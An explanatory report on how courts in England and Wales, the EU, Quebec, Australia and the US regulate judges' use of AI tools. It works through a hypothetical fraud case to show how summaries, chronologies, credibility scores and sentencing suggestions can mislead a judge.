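# What AI can and cannot safely do for judges in serious criminal and civil cases

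## The judge's work in serious cases and the AI tools now in use

Judges in several countries have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to find earlier decisions on a point of law, summarise long case files and compare pieces of evidence. Most of the tools rest on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Governments promote them chiefly to save time in courts that have more cases than they can hear. Senior judges in England and Wales have welcomed the tools on the condition that AI supports judicial decisions and does not replace them. They repeated this condition in October 2026 in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The condition requires different things at different stages of a case, because a judge does several jobs, and in some of them other people decide what happened.

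### Two fraud cases

If a finance director pays company money to suppliers that do not exist, the state may prosecute the director and the company may sue. The two cases go to different courts.

The prosecution goes to the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales. The judge's work there starts long before the trial. At the plea and trial preparation hearing, the defendant pleads guilty or not guilty, and the judge identifies the issues and sets a timetable for the evidence. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) describes listing rules, in force since October 2026, that also require court staff to meet the prosecutors three weeks before the trial week to review whether the case is ready.

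The judge then rules on admissibility, meaning whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence. A judge can exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair, and can stop the case if the evidence could not properly support a conviction. Once the jury has heard the evidence, the judge directs the jurors by explaining the law, reminding them of the main evidence and often giving them a written list of questions to answer. The jury alone decides the facts. It gives no reasons for its verdict, and if the verdict is guilty, the judge passes sentence.

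Even here the judge decides some of the facts. A guilty verdict may leave open how much the director took or who led the scheme, and the judge must settle these points before sentencing. The judge also decides alone in confiscation proceedings, where the court works out what the defendant gained from crime and how much of it to take back.

The company's own claim goes to the civil courts, where a judge almost always hears a fraud case without a jury. The judge reads the witness statements and documents, listens to the cross-examination, decides whom to believe, applies the law and writes a judgment with reasons, so that the losing side knows why it lost and an appeal court can examine the reasoning. A faulty AI summary could lead a Crown Court judge to give a wrong ruling or direction, but the jurors still hear the evidence for themselves. In the civil trial, the judge who reads the summary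 also decides the facts.

The two courts also require different degrees of certainty. In the criminal trial the prosecution must make the jury sure of guilt, traditionally called proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the civil trial the claimant must show that its account is more likely than not to be true, which is called the balance of probabilities. The House of Lords held in *Re B* (2008) that there is only one civil standard, so an allegation of fraud does not raise it, though a judge may bear in mind how unlikely the alleged conduct is in general. A jury can therefore acquit the director and a civil judge can find against the same person on the same documents without either being wrong. Both standards can apply within one criminal case. The judge must be sure of any disputed fact that would make the sentence heavier, but decides the sums in confiscation on the balance of probabilities.

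Fraud files grow large because the crime is hidden in ordinary business records. Each false payment has an invoice, an approval, a ledger entry, a bank transfer and messages, and to prove dishonesty the lawyers must usually show what a person knew on a particular date. Investigators copy whole phones and mail servers. The prosecution must then go through the material it does not intend to use and disclose whatever might undermine its case or help the defence. It often uses technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions on sample documents which others are probably relevant. The burden is so heavy that ministers commissioned a review, *Disclosure in the Digital Age*. They responded in July 2026 in the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026). The judge sees only what the parties put before the court, but in a long fraud trial that can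 still run to many thousands of pages.

### Plans for criminal trials without a jury

Judges may soon try some serious criminal cases without a jury. In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, the retired senior judge Sir Brian Leveson proposed that a judge and two magistrates try cases with a likely sentence of three years or less, according to a summary by the law reform charity JUSTICE. A judge alone would try certain serious and complex cases, such as complex fraud. Ministers went further in their Courts and Tribunals Bill, but on 4 October 2026 they announced in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) that they were scrapping the general plan for judge-alone trials. They kept it for "technical and lengthy fraud and financial offences", citing the burden that months-long trials place on jurors.

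How many trials this would cover depends on the drafting. During the committee debate of April 2026, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026), the opposition spokesman Kieran Mullan objected that a single listed offence among the charges would bring a case within the clause, and he moved an amendment requiring every charge to be a listed offence. The House of Lords received the bill in mid-October, and JUSTICE, which opposes restricting jury trial, was briefing peers for the report stage in November. If the fraud provision becomes law, a Crown Court judge in such a case will read the file and find the facts, as a civil judge does now, but to the criminal standard and with a person's liberty at stake.

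### How the tools produce an answer

An LLM is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, its developer has it predict each next word, or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text, and adjusts the numbers when the predictions are poor. Further training shapes the output into useful answers. When a judge types in a question, the model calculates the probability of each possible next word or part of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

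The model does not look anything up in that loop. It produces text that fits the patterns of its training data, and true statements usually fit them well, but so do some false ones. False or invented output is called hallucination. Legal citations are especially prone to it because their form is so regular (a case name, a year and a report reference) that a model can produce a perfect-looking citation to a case no court ever decided. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which one American judge gave an example. The judge's law clerk had written a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system for a memo on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The judge did not know which system the clerk had used, and the story does not show how often such errors occur.

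Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem by searching a collection of documents before the model answers. The provider first divides the collection, such as a library of judgments or the papers in one case, into short passages. For each question, the software finds the passages closest to it in wording or meaning and adds them to the model's instructions. The model then writes its answer from those passages and attaches references, which the judge can open and read.

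The design makes invented cases rarer but does not prevent other errors. Jaitley and colleagues point out that the established legal publishers hold the actual case law and can use it to limit fake citations, but that it is harder to stop a tool from misdescribing what a real case decided. A misgrounded citation refers to a real source that does not support the statement it is cited for.

A tool can also leave out a fact, an authority or a qualification that matters legally, even if everything it writes is true. For example, a summary of the finance director's file might record that he approved forty payments to a false supplier but omit an email in which the company's auditor assured him that the supplier was genuine. Every sentence in the summary would be true, but a reader would get a false picture of what he knew. The search may have failed to fetch the email, or the model may have dropped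 it while shortening the text. Either way, the summary contains no suspect sentence for the judge to check, which makes the omission harder to catch than an invented case, whose name the judge can look up.

Three uses of AI recur in the courts' plans. Precedent search finds earlier decisions relevant to a ruling or judgment. Summarisation condenses witness statements, written arguments or whole files before a hearing. Evidence analysis builds timelines, compares accounts and identifies contradictions. It comes closest to fact-finding, because whether two statements are inconsistent depends on how they are interpreted.

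### England and Wales

The best-known plan is for the Crown Court. On 9 June 2026 David Lammy, then Lord Chancellor, announced "AI legal assistants" for routine casework, including research and case analysis. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, legal experts and AI developers will build the assistants together, and the assistants will be trialled in "highly controlled environments" before any use in court. A separate tool is to help judges with listing (the scheduling of cases) by identifying cases ready for trial and grouping similar hearings. The next day, New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) noted that the assistants were "yet to be developed". When the Law Gazette reported the plan, the ministry had not confirmed a date or the participants.

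It is also unclear who would use them. The ministry wrote of supporting "legal professionals and staff", while Scottish Legal News' *England* reported that judges would have assistants to help them prepare criminal cases. This matters because the opposing barrister can attack a poor AI analysis in open court if a barrister relies on it, but nobody else may know it exists if a judge relies on it in private.

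A record queue of cases lies behind the plan. The Crown Court had 80,203 open cases at the end of December 2025, and the magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crime, had another 379,400, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. By October 2026 the Crown Court figure was nearly 81,000, and almost a third of those cases had been waiting a year or longer. Research assistants may not shorten the queue much. The Judiciary of England and Wales names many years of underinvestment as the most significant cause, and faster legal research does not provide courtrooms or staff. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, made a similar point when he welcomed the plan, and asked the ministry to evaluate the pilot thoroughly and publish the results.

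Few public signs of progress have appeared since June. In July the judiciary reported that the criminal justice agencies had agreed that strong guardrails, transparency requirements and strict confidentiality rules were needed. Work to "develop, test and implement" the tools was still under way, and judges and the courts service were exploring the use of AI in listing. In October the government replied to all 180 of Leveson's recommendations. The Ministry of Justice's announcement, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), highlighted video hearings for defendants in police custody and new case coordinators, and did not mention the assistants.

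Judges can already use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an LLM assistant for everyday office work, on their official computers under the judiciary's AI guidance. In April, HMCTS (2026), the agency that runs the courts, said it was exploring AI for transcription, case summarisation, search and anonymisation.

Transcription tools are the most widely deployed. Every probation officer in England and Wales now has Justice Transcribe, a government-built tool that records and transcribes speech. In a pilot in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, it gives tribunal judges a live transcript of evidence and argument and turns the transcript into structured case notes. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* reports less note-taking and faster preparation of decisions as early results, but gives no figures.

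In probation, Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court* reports a saving "equivalent to around 133,000 hours" over more than 800,000 meetings since October 2025. The ministry's AI website had earlier reported 25,000 hours saved over 150,000 meetings. Both work out at about ten minutes a meeting, which looks more like a fixed allowance multiplied by the number of meetings than measured time. A saving in probation interviews also would not automatically carry over to a tribunal, where a witness's exact words can decide the case.

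In June, the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, described the division of labour she has in mind to the Law Gazette as "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". Transcription and listing fit her description of AI's share fairly well. Case analysis fits it less well, because deciding which parts of a file matter is a good part of judging.

### India and the United States

India is testing a research tool made specifically for judges. The law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told parliament in a written reply on 31 July 2026 that the Legal Research Analysis Assistant and Digital Courts 2.1 were in pilot testing (IANS, *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India*, 2026). Digital Courts 2.1 is a case management platform with voice-to-text and translation for dictating orders and judgments. The National Informatics Centre, a state technology body, developed both.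 The government has set aside 53.57 crore rupees (about 536 million) for AI and other new technology in the current phase of its courts programme. The policies of the Supreme Court and the High Courts govern how judges may use AI.

Pilots show which tools are available to courts, but the most useful evidence of what judges actually do is the American survey by Jaitley and colleagues. They believe it is the first to use a random sample of federal judges, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). Sampling matters a great deal. Every judge who took part in a report by the National Center for State Courts used generative AI, but the researchers had chosen early adopters, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

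Jaitley and colleagues compiled a list of 1,738 serving federal judges and drew a random sample of 502, with each of four types of judge represented in proportion to its numbers. They emailed the sample a short questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) responded. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly, and 38.4% never had. Use also varied by type of court.

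| Type of judge | Responses | Use AI daily or weekly | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| District court | 43 | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| Magistrate | 32 | 21.9% | 37.5% |
| Bankruptcy | 31 | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| All, including six appeal judges | 112 | 22.4% | 38.4% |

District judges preside over most trials of serious federal crime and large civil fraud claims, so regular use appears to be lowest among the judges who handle the highest-stakes cases. However, the gap is based on very few people, since 13.9% of 43 is six judges.

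The judges preferred tools built for lawyers. More of them had used the AI research functions of Westlaw, a long-established legal database, than ChatGPT (38.4% against 28.6%). Legal research was the most common task, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only 4.5% used AI to inform decisions, and two judges (1.8%) ticked "make decisions". The questionnaire had no follow-up question about what those two meant.

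With 112 responses, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way for the overall figures. The judges who ignored the email may differ from those who answered. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, or those who use it may have been more reluctant to say so. Some answers also conflict. When asked about tasks, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, but fifteen of them had reported using one of the named tools in the previous question. Some may not count an AI function inside a familiar database as AI.

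Law clerks do much of the research in American chambers, so a judge's own use of AI is only part of the use there. Judges reported that staff used AI for legal research in 39.8% of chambers, and the researchers think this figure is more likely to be too low than too high. About a third of the judges permitted or encouraged such use, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without banning it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Most judges either had not been offered AI training by their court's administration or were unsure whether they had. Some said they did not know what their staff used AI for.

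## Where court rules separate help from decision

The two American judges who ticked "make decisions" may have let a chatbot choose between the parties, or only asked it to propose a hearing date. Most courts with written rules on AI let judges use it for help but forbid them to let it decide. The rules differ a good deal on what counts as help.

A tool assists a judge when it produces material that the judge can check and reject. It substitutes for the judge when it makes a finding of fact or a legal judgment and the judge adopts it. (A finding of fact is the court's conclusion about what happened, reached on the evidence and to the required standard of proof.) Suppose a tool's output includes the statement that the finance director approved a payment on 3 March, with a link to the approval form. The judge can check this by opening the form. If the output instead includes the statement that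 the director knew by 3 March that the supplier did not exist, the judge has no single document to check it against. A court has to infer knowledge from many documents and from the director's own evidence, and here the tool has made that inference. Adjudicative overreach is output of this kind from a tool meant only to assist.

Much of what judges would like from AI falls between these two examples. A tool that picks twenty emails out of ten thousand has made no finding, but the judge will probably think about the case in terms of those twenty. Daily Journal's *The art of judging in the era of AI* describes a related effect, "discretion flattening". Even though the tool has not formally decided anything, a judge who reads its polished analysis may not notice that the law allows several outcomes, or may know this and still start from the one the tool put forward.

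### England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales work under two documents. The guidance of 31 October 2025 is for individual judges and their staff. The position statement of 9 October 2026 is for the senior judges and officials who choose and test the tools.

The guidance, reproduced in full in EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, includes this rule on evidence: "Judges must always read the underlying documents." AI may assist judges, but it cannot replace their direct engagement with the evidence. Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name.

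The judiciary considers AI potentially useful for summarising large bodies of text, suggesting topics for a presentation, and handling emails and meeting notes. It does not recommend AI for legal research, because AI is a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently, though it may remind a judge of material they would recognise as correct. It also does not recommend AI for legal analysis, because "current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

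Both objections depend on how good the tools are. The quality of public chatbots in October 2025 is weak evidence of how good the tools available to judges are now, and a system that searches a maintained library of judgments and links to them partly answers the objection about verification. But the rule about reading the documents would apply even if a tool made no mistakes.

The ministry wants to test the planned Crown Court assistants for legal research, a use that the judges' own guidance does not recommend. It says AI will play no role in judicial decisions, Scottish Legal News reported. The plan is compatible with the guidance if the assistants work from authoritative legal sources, but the judiciary has not revised the guidance to explain when research with such a tool would be acceptable.

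The position statement also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and the judge remains fully accountable for it (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Scottish Legal News reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion.

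Taken literally, the duty to verify every output means that a judge who uses a summary of 5,000 pages must know what is in those pages to check that nothing important is missing. A judge who obeys both documents therefore still reads the file, and the summary mainly helps the judge understand the case sooner and find passages again faster. The prohibition is harder to apply than the duty because it depends so much on what "displace" means. If a judge reads an AI assessment of a witness, thinks it over and agrees, it is not obvious whether the tool has displaced the judge's assessment or only informed it.

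Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom, offer enterprise data protection (business-grade terms on how the supplier handles the data) and have web access switched off. Switching off web access keeps case papers from leaking through searches and stops the tool from bringing in facts from the internet that the parties have never seen. But it also makes the tool less useful for legal research. Unless the court connects it to a legal database, it answers from its training, and the guidance warns that the "view" of the law which LLMs acquire in training often rests heavily on American and historic law.

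The judiciary has piloted seven kinds of use:

- summarising
- transcription
- redaction
- rewriting in accessible language
- administrative and leadership tasks
- building chronologies
- document analysis

According to Rose, the pilots also tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed, and the lessons shaped the statement. His account includes no error rates. "Document analysis" could cover anything from finding every invoice above £10,000 to comparing two witnesses' accounts. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead, so in practice the group will rule on many of the doubtful uses.

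In a speech reported in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), Birss explained how judges use AI to anonymise judgments, especially in family cases. The judge writes the judgment in the normal way, the tool suggests changes for an anonymised version, and the judge accepts or refuses them. This use raises little difficulty because the judge has already decided the case before using the tool.

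### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act regulates even AI that only helps judges. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular case (Annex III, point 8(a)). High-risk systems are lawful, but their suppliers and users must meet duties on matters such as risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A tool that an English judge would describe as only support can therefore fall into the most heavily regulated class of permitted systems.

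The principle that judges must decide appears in recital 61 of the Act's preamble, which reads "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not bind anyone by itself. Recital 61 also excludes AI used for purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff, from the high-risk class.

Courts and suppliers have longer to prepare than the Act first gave them. Its duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

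Under Article 6(3), a system covered by Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of the decision, as ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. The grounds useful to courts cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, or do a preparatory task before a person makes the assessment.

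The European Commission published its reading of these rules in May 2026 as *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Neither the draft nor the final version will be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Comments closed on 23 June, with no timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The draft differs sharply from the English approach on one general principle. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, although the Act requires it once a system is in that class. A supplier therefore cannot remove a drafting tool from the high-risk class by promising that a judge will approve every word.

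The European Commission's online service desk for the Act gives worked examples for courts. If a judge searches a database by keyword or by general area of law, such as financial crime, the Commission treats the software as a search engine. If the software analyses the facts of the case, selects the precedents and suggests how they apply, it is high-risk and no exception is available. A judge might use the same product to search case law for "false invoices dishonesty", which falls in the first category, and to ask which authorities govern a pasted summary of the finance director's case, which falls in the second.

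Suppliers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. The Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that extracts facts from claims, finds similar decisions and prepares text for the judgment. Fact extraction alone could qualify as a preparatory task, but it is part of a high-risk system when joined to the other two functions, because the combined output may influence the decision.

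Transcription is outside point 8(a), even where the transcript becomes part of the court file and mistakes in it could affect someone's fundamental rights. This may change if another system then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments. The Act therefore classifies tools by their purpose, not by the damage a mistake could do. A transcript that drops the word "not" from the director's answer about the supplier could mislead a court more than a mediocre draft judgment that the judge rewrites.

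### Canada, Australia and the American states

Many other jurisdictions have guidelines for judges on using AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, part of an October 2025 report to the government of Victoria, Australia, lists Brazil, Colombia, Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea among them. Such guidelines commonly bar judges from delegating decisions. Judges had to separate help from decision long before AI, and the Canadian Judicial Council applies the ban equally to law clerks and computer programs.

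Quebec has the most explicit test. Its courts adopted joint guidelines on 31 August 2026, some months after the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The text, in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, takes the form of recommendations. Judges must not use AI if the purpose or the effect is to do any of the following:

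- determine the legal outcome
- assess credibility or interpret disputed facts
- interpret the relevance of facts
- formulate the reasons for a decision

Because the rule includes the word "effect", a judge who only wanted a neutral overview still breaks it if the overview determines what is relevant.

The Quebec courts also distinguish between descriptive and normative selection of material. In descriptive selection, a tool reports who said or wrote what, and in what order, so that the judge can check it against the source. Normative selection means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, which only the judge may do. This distinction describes the problem better than a simple contrast between support and replacement, but it is still difficult to apply because every summary leaves something out, and choosing what to omit usually involves judging relevance. The distinction works best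 when the judge supplies the criterion, for example by asking for every payment approval in date order.

For now, Quebec's judges may use AI only in narrow ways. They have no approved institutional tool, and they should not give any AI tool their draft judgments, their notes on a current case or legally protected information. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside those categories. The checklist also includes a question about whether the judge worked out an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This is a sensible precaution against anchoring, and few other courts have anything like it.

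The Victorian Law Reform Commission, by contrast, advised against detailed lists. It thought any list of approved uses would soon be out of date, and preferred a framework for assessing each tool before courts adopt it. It recommended that guidelines prohibit AI for judicial decision-making and make clear that the ban does not cover supportive uses. It accepted that the boundary is hard to find. The New York City Bar Association had likewise told New York's courts that the point at which a court uses AI to render a decision "may not always be clear". The Commission's examples suggest it would allow chronologies, summaries and help with single-issue research, urge caution where AI restructures material, and rule out predictive analytics and AI assistants that comment on a judge's drafts.

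The Supreme Court of Victoria had told the Commission that it had no plans for judicial guidelines, but it issued some in May 2026. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) prohibits judges from using generative AI for decision-making. They may use AI to organise and locate case materials, produce summaries and chronologies, help with legal research, and proofread. These uses do not replace reading or hearing the evidence, or finding the facts. As in England, judges may use only approved tools for casework.

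New South Wales is stricter. Since November 2024, its judges may not use generative AI to formulate their reasons, or to assess or analyse evidence when preparing them. Non-judicial members of Australia's federal Administrative Review Tribunal may not ask generative AI for guidance on the outcome of a case or use it to produce any part of their reasons.

New York's interim policy, adopted in October 2025, relies more on controlling tools and training people. Judges and staff must complete AI training and use approved platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Chat, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). More than 200 judges and staff had recently finished a pilot of Copilot Chat. The policy gives preference to private models, which PYMNTS describes as systems under the court's supervision with no connection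 to public or data-sharing systems. These controls protect confidential papers well but do less to keep a judge's reasoning independent, because a judge can still ask a secure chatbot which side should win.

South Carolina allows generative AI to draft orders and opinions under direct human oversight and approval, and Utah permits its use in preparing draft documents. In the Indian state of Kerala, courts may not use AI to arrive at any finding, order or judgment.

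Rules and guidance differ even on whether AI may correct a judge's English. The Supreme Court of Victoria permits proofreading. New South Wales forbids it for judgments and bars entering any part of a draft into a generative AI program. Quebec allows AI to correct text the judge has written, except draft judgments. The European Commission doubts that a proofreading tool falls within point 8(a), and would exempt it anyway as an improvement to completed human work. The Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes a warning that rewriting a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning, which supports the stricter courts. For example, changing "the director must have known" to "the director should have known" would turn a finding of knowledge into one of carelessness.

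### Six borderline tasks

The finance director's case tests these rules. In the table, "silent" means the rule does not name the task, and any view that follows applies the rule's general wording. "England and Wales" combines the guidance and the position statement.

| Task for the tool | England and Wales | EU AI Act, with the Commission's examples | Quebec | Supreme Court of Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
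| Chronology | Assistance; piloted | Not high-risk if it only organises | Allowed, from items the judge has identified | Allowed |
| Ranked list of issues | Silent | Silent; probably high-risk | Ruled out | Silent |
| Draft of the agreed facts | Silent; close to a summary | High-risk within a judgment-drafting system; otherwise silent | Allowed if purely descriptive | Silent; close to a summary |
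| Draft jury direction | Silent | Silent; probably high-risk if fitted to the facts | Silent; probably ruled out as legal reasoning | Silent |
| Credibility score | Ruled out if it displaces the judge's assessment | High-risk | Ruled out | Ruled out if generative AI produces it |
| Proposed sentence | Ruled out if it determines the sentence; silent on suggestions | High-risk | Ruled out | Ruled out if generative AI produces it |

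**Chronology.** The rules come closest to agreement on chronologies, and they may be too relaxed. The European Commission assumes that a tool can reconstruct a timeline "without analysing, evaluating or drawing conclusions from that material". Often it can, but suppose the form approving a payment is dated 3 March, the ledger gives 5 March, and the director received a warning about the supplier on 4 March. A tool that includes only the form's date or only the ledger's has in effect decided whether he approved the payment after the warning. The tool is still only assisting if it shows both dates with links to both documents.

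Quebec requires the judge to identify the events first, which avoids much of the risk. But in a large fraud file, finding the events is most of the work, so AI would save Quebec's judges little time. The New South Wales ban on analysing evidence may also cover chronologies, if putting events in order counts as analysis.

Listing the points in dispute from the parties' written arguments is a kind of summary. Ranking them involves a judgment about what the case is about, such as when an AI tool puts the director's knowledge first and the auditor's assurance ninth. Under Quebec's test, this ranking is normative selection, and judges may not use AI for it. In England and Wales, whether they can may depend on what the judiciary means by "document analysis".

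The European position depends on timing. The European Commission would exempt a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out factual questions the draft has missed, provided it does not suggest the answers. A tool that ranked the same questions and gave them to the judge before drafting began could not be exempted as improving completed work, so its supplier would have to argue that ranking is merely preparatory. The distinction makes sense, because a judge who has already written a reasoned draft can weigh the tool's points against their own reasoning. The Victorian Law Reform Commission, however, would apparently rule out the check on a finished draft, since it groups AI comments on drafts with decision-making.

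**Draft of the agreed facts.** In an English criminal trial, the prosecution and defence can agree facts in writing, and the jury then need not hear evidence about them. If both sides have signed the document, a tool that rewrites it in clear prose makes no finding, and the judge can compare the two texts in minutes. Letting the tool infer what the parties agree on is dangerous because it may wrongly treat silence as agreement, for example by recording a payment as admitted when the defendant has said nothing about it.

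Quebec separates help from decision fairly well. Judges there may use AI text for the purely descriptive part of a document, but not for disputed facts, and they must verify all of it, rework it as necessary and adopt it as their own. New South Wales would probably not allow AI text even for undisputed facts if the passage were to go into the judge's reasons.

**Draft jury direction.** None of these rules covers directions to a jury, a notable gap for England and Wales given the plans for the Crown Court. A direction is a statement of law by the judge, and a mistake in it can lead to a successful appeal. Rules about "decisions" and "reasons" fit it badly because it is neither a verdict nor a reasoned judgment. A tool that only retrieves a standard passage on the burden of proof is working as a search engine. But a tool that explains to the jury what dishonesty means for a director who relied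 on an auditor is applying the law to the facts, and would be high-risk under the European Commission's reasoning on precedent selection.

Judges normally discuss their directions with the advocates before giving them, so both sides have a chance to spot a mistake. An AI draft of a direction may therefore be safer than an AI chronology that only the judge sees, even though the direction is much closer to the judge's core work.

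A tool might read the director's interview and his evidence in court and give him 34 out of 100 for credibility. Quebec expressly prohibits this, and New South Wales prohibits using generative AI to assess evidence. In England and Wales, the only argument that the tool escapes the prohibition is that the score informs the judge's assessment without replacing it. That argument fails because the judge must verify the output. A judge can check whether two statements conflict by reading them, but no document in the file shows whether 34 is the right number. Output that the judge cannot check is not assistance in the sense defined above, however modestly the supplier labels it.

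The AI Act does not forbid the score but treats it as a high-risk use under point 8(a), so the supplier would have to meet the Act's requirements from December 2027. Victoria has a different gap. The Supreme Court defines AI broadly, with generative AI as one type, but its ban on decision-making names only generative AI. A conventional statistical model that outputs a number may therefore fall outside the ban's wording, although the court would still have to approve the tool. The Law Reform Commission's wording, which covered all AI, would have avoided this problem.

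**Proposed sentence.** If the jury convicts the director, a tool might propose five years' imprisonment. England and Wales forbid AI to determine the outcome or displace the judge's discretion, but the judiciary has not said whether a tool may suggest a figure for the judge to review and approve. Quebec's guidelines rule this out, because they cover AI text that steers the outcome as well as text that determines it. The European Commission's closest example is a system that drafts decisions in small claims, which is high-risk with no exception because it works so close to the decision. That reasoning applies with more force to a prison sentence. New York's advisory committee has called for strict limits on AI in bail and sentencing, but not a ban.

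A more modest request would be for a table of past sentences for frauds of similar size, with a link to each judgment so that the judge can check every row. Even so, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body, has advised "the most extreme reservations" about systems that show judges what their colleagues decided and lock them into the mass of precedents. A judge who sees forty sentences of four to six years will need a good reason to impose two years, even if the tool recommends nothing.

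## Summarising the case file

Of the uses that most court rules allow, summarising seems likely to save the most time in a long fraud case. But every summary leaves something out, and a tool summarising a long file drops material at several points.

### How a tool condenses a long file

An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The limit varies between models and has grown quickly, so many current models can read several hundred pages at once. A file of 5,000 pages with 400 words on each contains two million words, which is too much for many of them. The usual solution is to split the file into parts that fit and have the model summarise each part. The model then merges these summaries into one text without access to the original documents.

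Suppose the software splits the file into 100 parts of 50 pages each, and the model reduces each part to one page. It then merges these pages in groups of ten, again producing one page per group. The judge receives ten pages, each summarising 500 pages of evidence, and information from any single email is included only if the model keeps it in both rounds. If each round kept 90% of the important facts, the final text would contain 81% of them.

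Before a model can summarise scanned pages, software must convert them to text, and it may miss a handwritten note in a margin or scramble a table of payments. Hidden text in a filed document, such as white letters on a white background, can also mislead an AI tool, according to the English guidance reproduced by EIN.

Splitting the file separates documents that explain each other. An accounts clerk's warning about the false supplier might be in part 12, and the finance director's email about "the query from accounts" in part 61. When the model summarises part 61 without the warning, the email looks like routine correspondence. Designers often let neighbouring parts overlap, which keeps sentences at the boundaries whole but does not bring together two documents more than 2,000 pages apart.

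The partial summaries lose qualifications as well as facts. A witness's "I think it was in March" may become "it was in March". When the model merges the summaries, it removes repetition and smooths the text, and if two witnesses dated a meeting differently, only one date may remain. The model cannot restore what an earlier step dropped, because it no longer has the documents. Page references can also disappear during merging or end up beside the wrong sentence.

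A model whose context window can hold the whole case file doesn't need to split the file and merge partial summaries, but it still has to select what to include. With retrieval-augmented generation, the summary cannot include any document the search misses.

### A fraud summary with one email missing

Suppose a judge asks for a summary of the evidence against the finance director and receives this:

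> Between January and June the finance director approved forty payments to the supplier, worth £1.2 million in total. The supplier had no staff and no premises. On 4 March an accounts clerk warned him that she could not trace it. He approved eleven more payments after the warning. In interview he said he had believed the supplier was genuine.

Every sentence is true. But the file also contains an email of 5 March, in which the director forwarded the clerk's warning to the company's solicitor and asked whether the company should stop paying. (Emails to a lawyer asking for advice are normally confidential, so assume that the company has agreed to release this one.)

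The email matters because of how English law defines dishonesty. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the court first decides what the person actually knew or believed about the facts. It then asks whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. Someone who reads only the summary will probably conclude that the director ignored a warning, and his answer in interview will look like an excuse. Someone who also reads the email will learn that he showed the warning to a lawyer within a day, which would be odd if he knew that the supplier was false.

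The email could leave a jury less than sure of his guilt, and it could change the outcome of the civil claim. It does not clear him, because he may have misled the solicitor or wanted something to point to later. A court would need to know what the solicitor replied and when the eleven payments went out.

At trial the director's barrister would almost certainly put the email before the court, which limits the damage. The omission is more dangerous before the hearing, when the judge forms a first impression, and months afterwards, if the judge rereads the summary while writing the judgment. It is also more dangerous when the director has no lawyer.

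The same email can illustrate the other kinds of error. Invention adds something that is not in the file, such as a reply from the solicitor approving the payments. Distortion changes something that is in the file, so that "asked for advice" becomes "acted on advice". A summary with slanted emphasis mentions the email only in a closing clause, after three paragraphs on the warning.

A judge can find inventions and distortions in a summary by checking the documents it cites, but must know the rest of the file to find omissions. Slanted emphasis is even harder to find, because the judge must also have formed an independent view of what matters.

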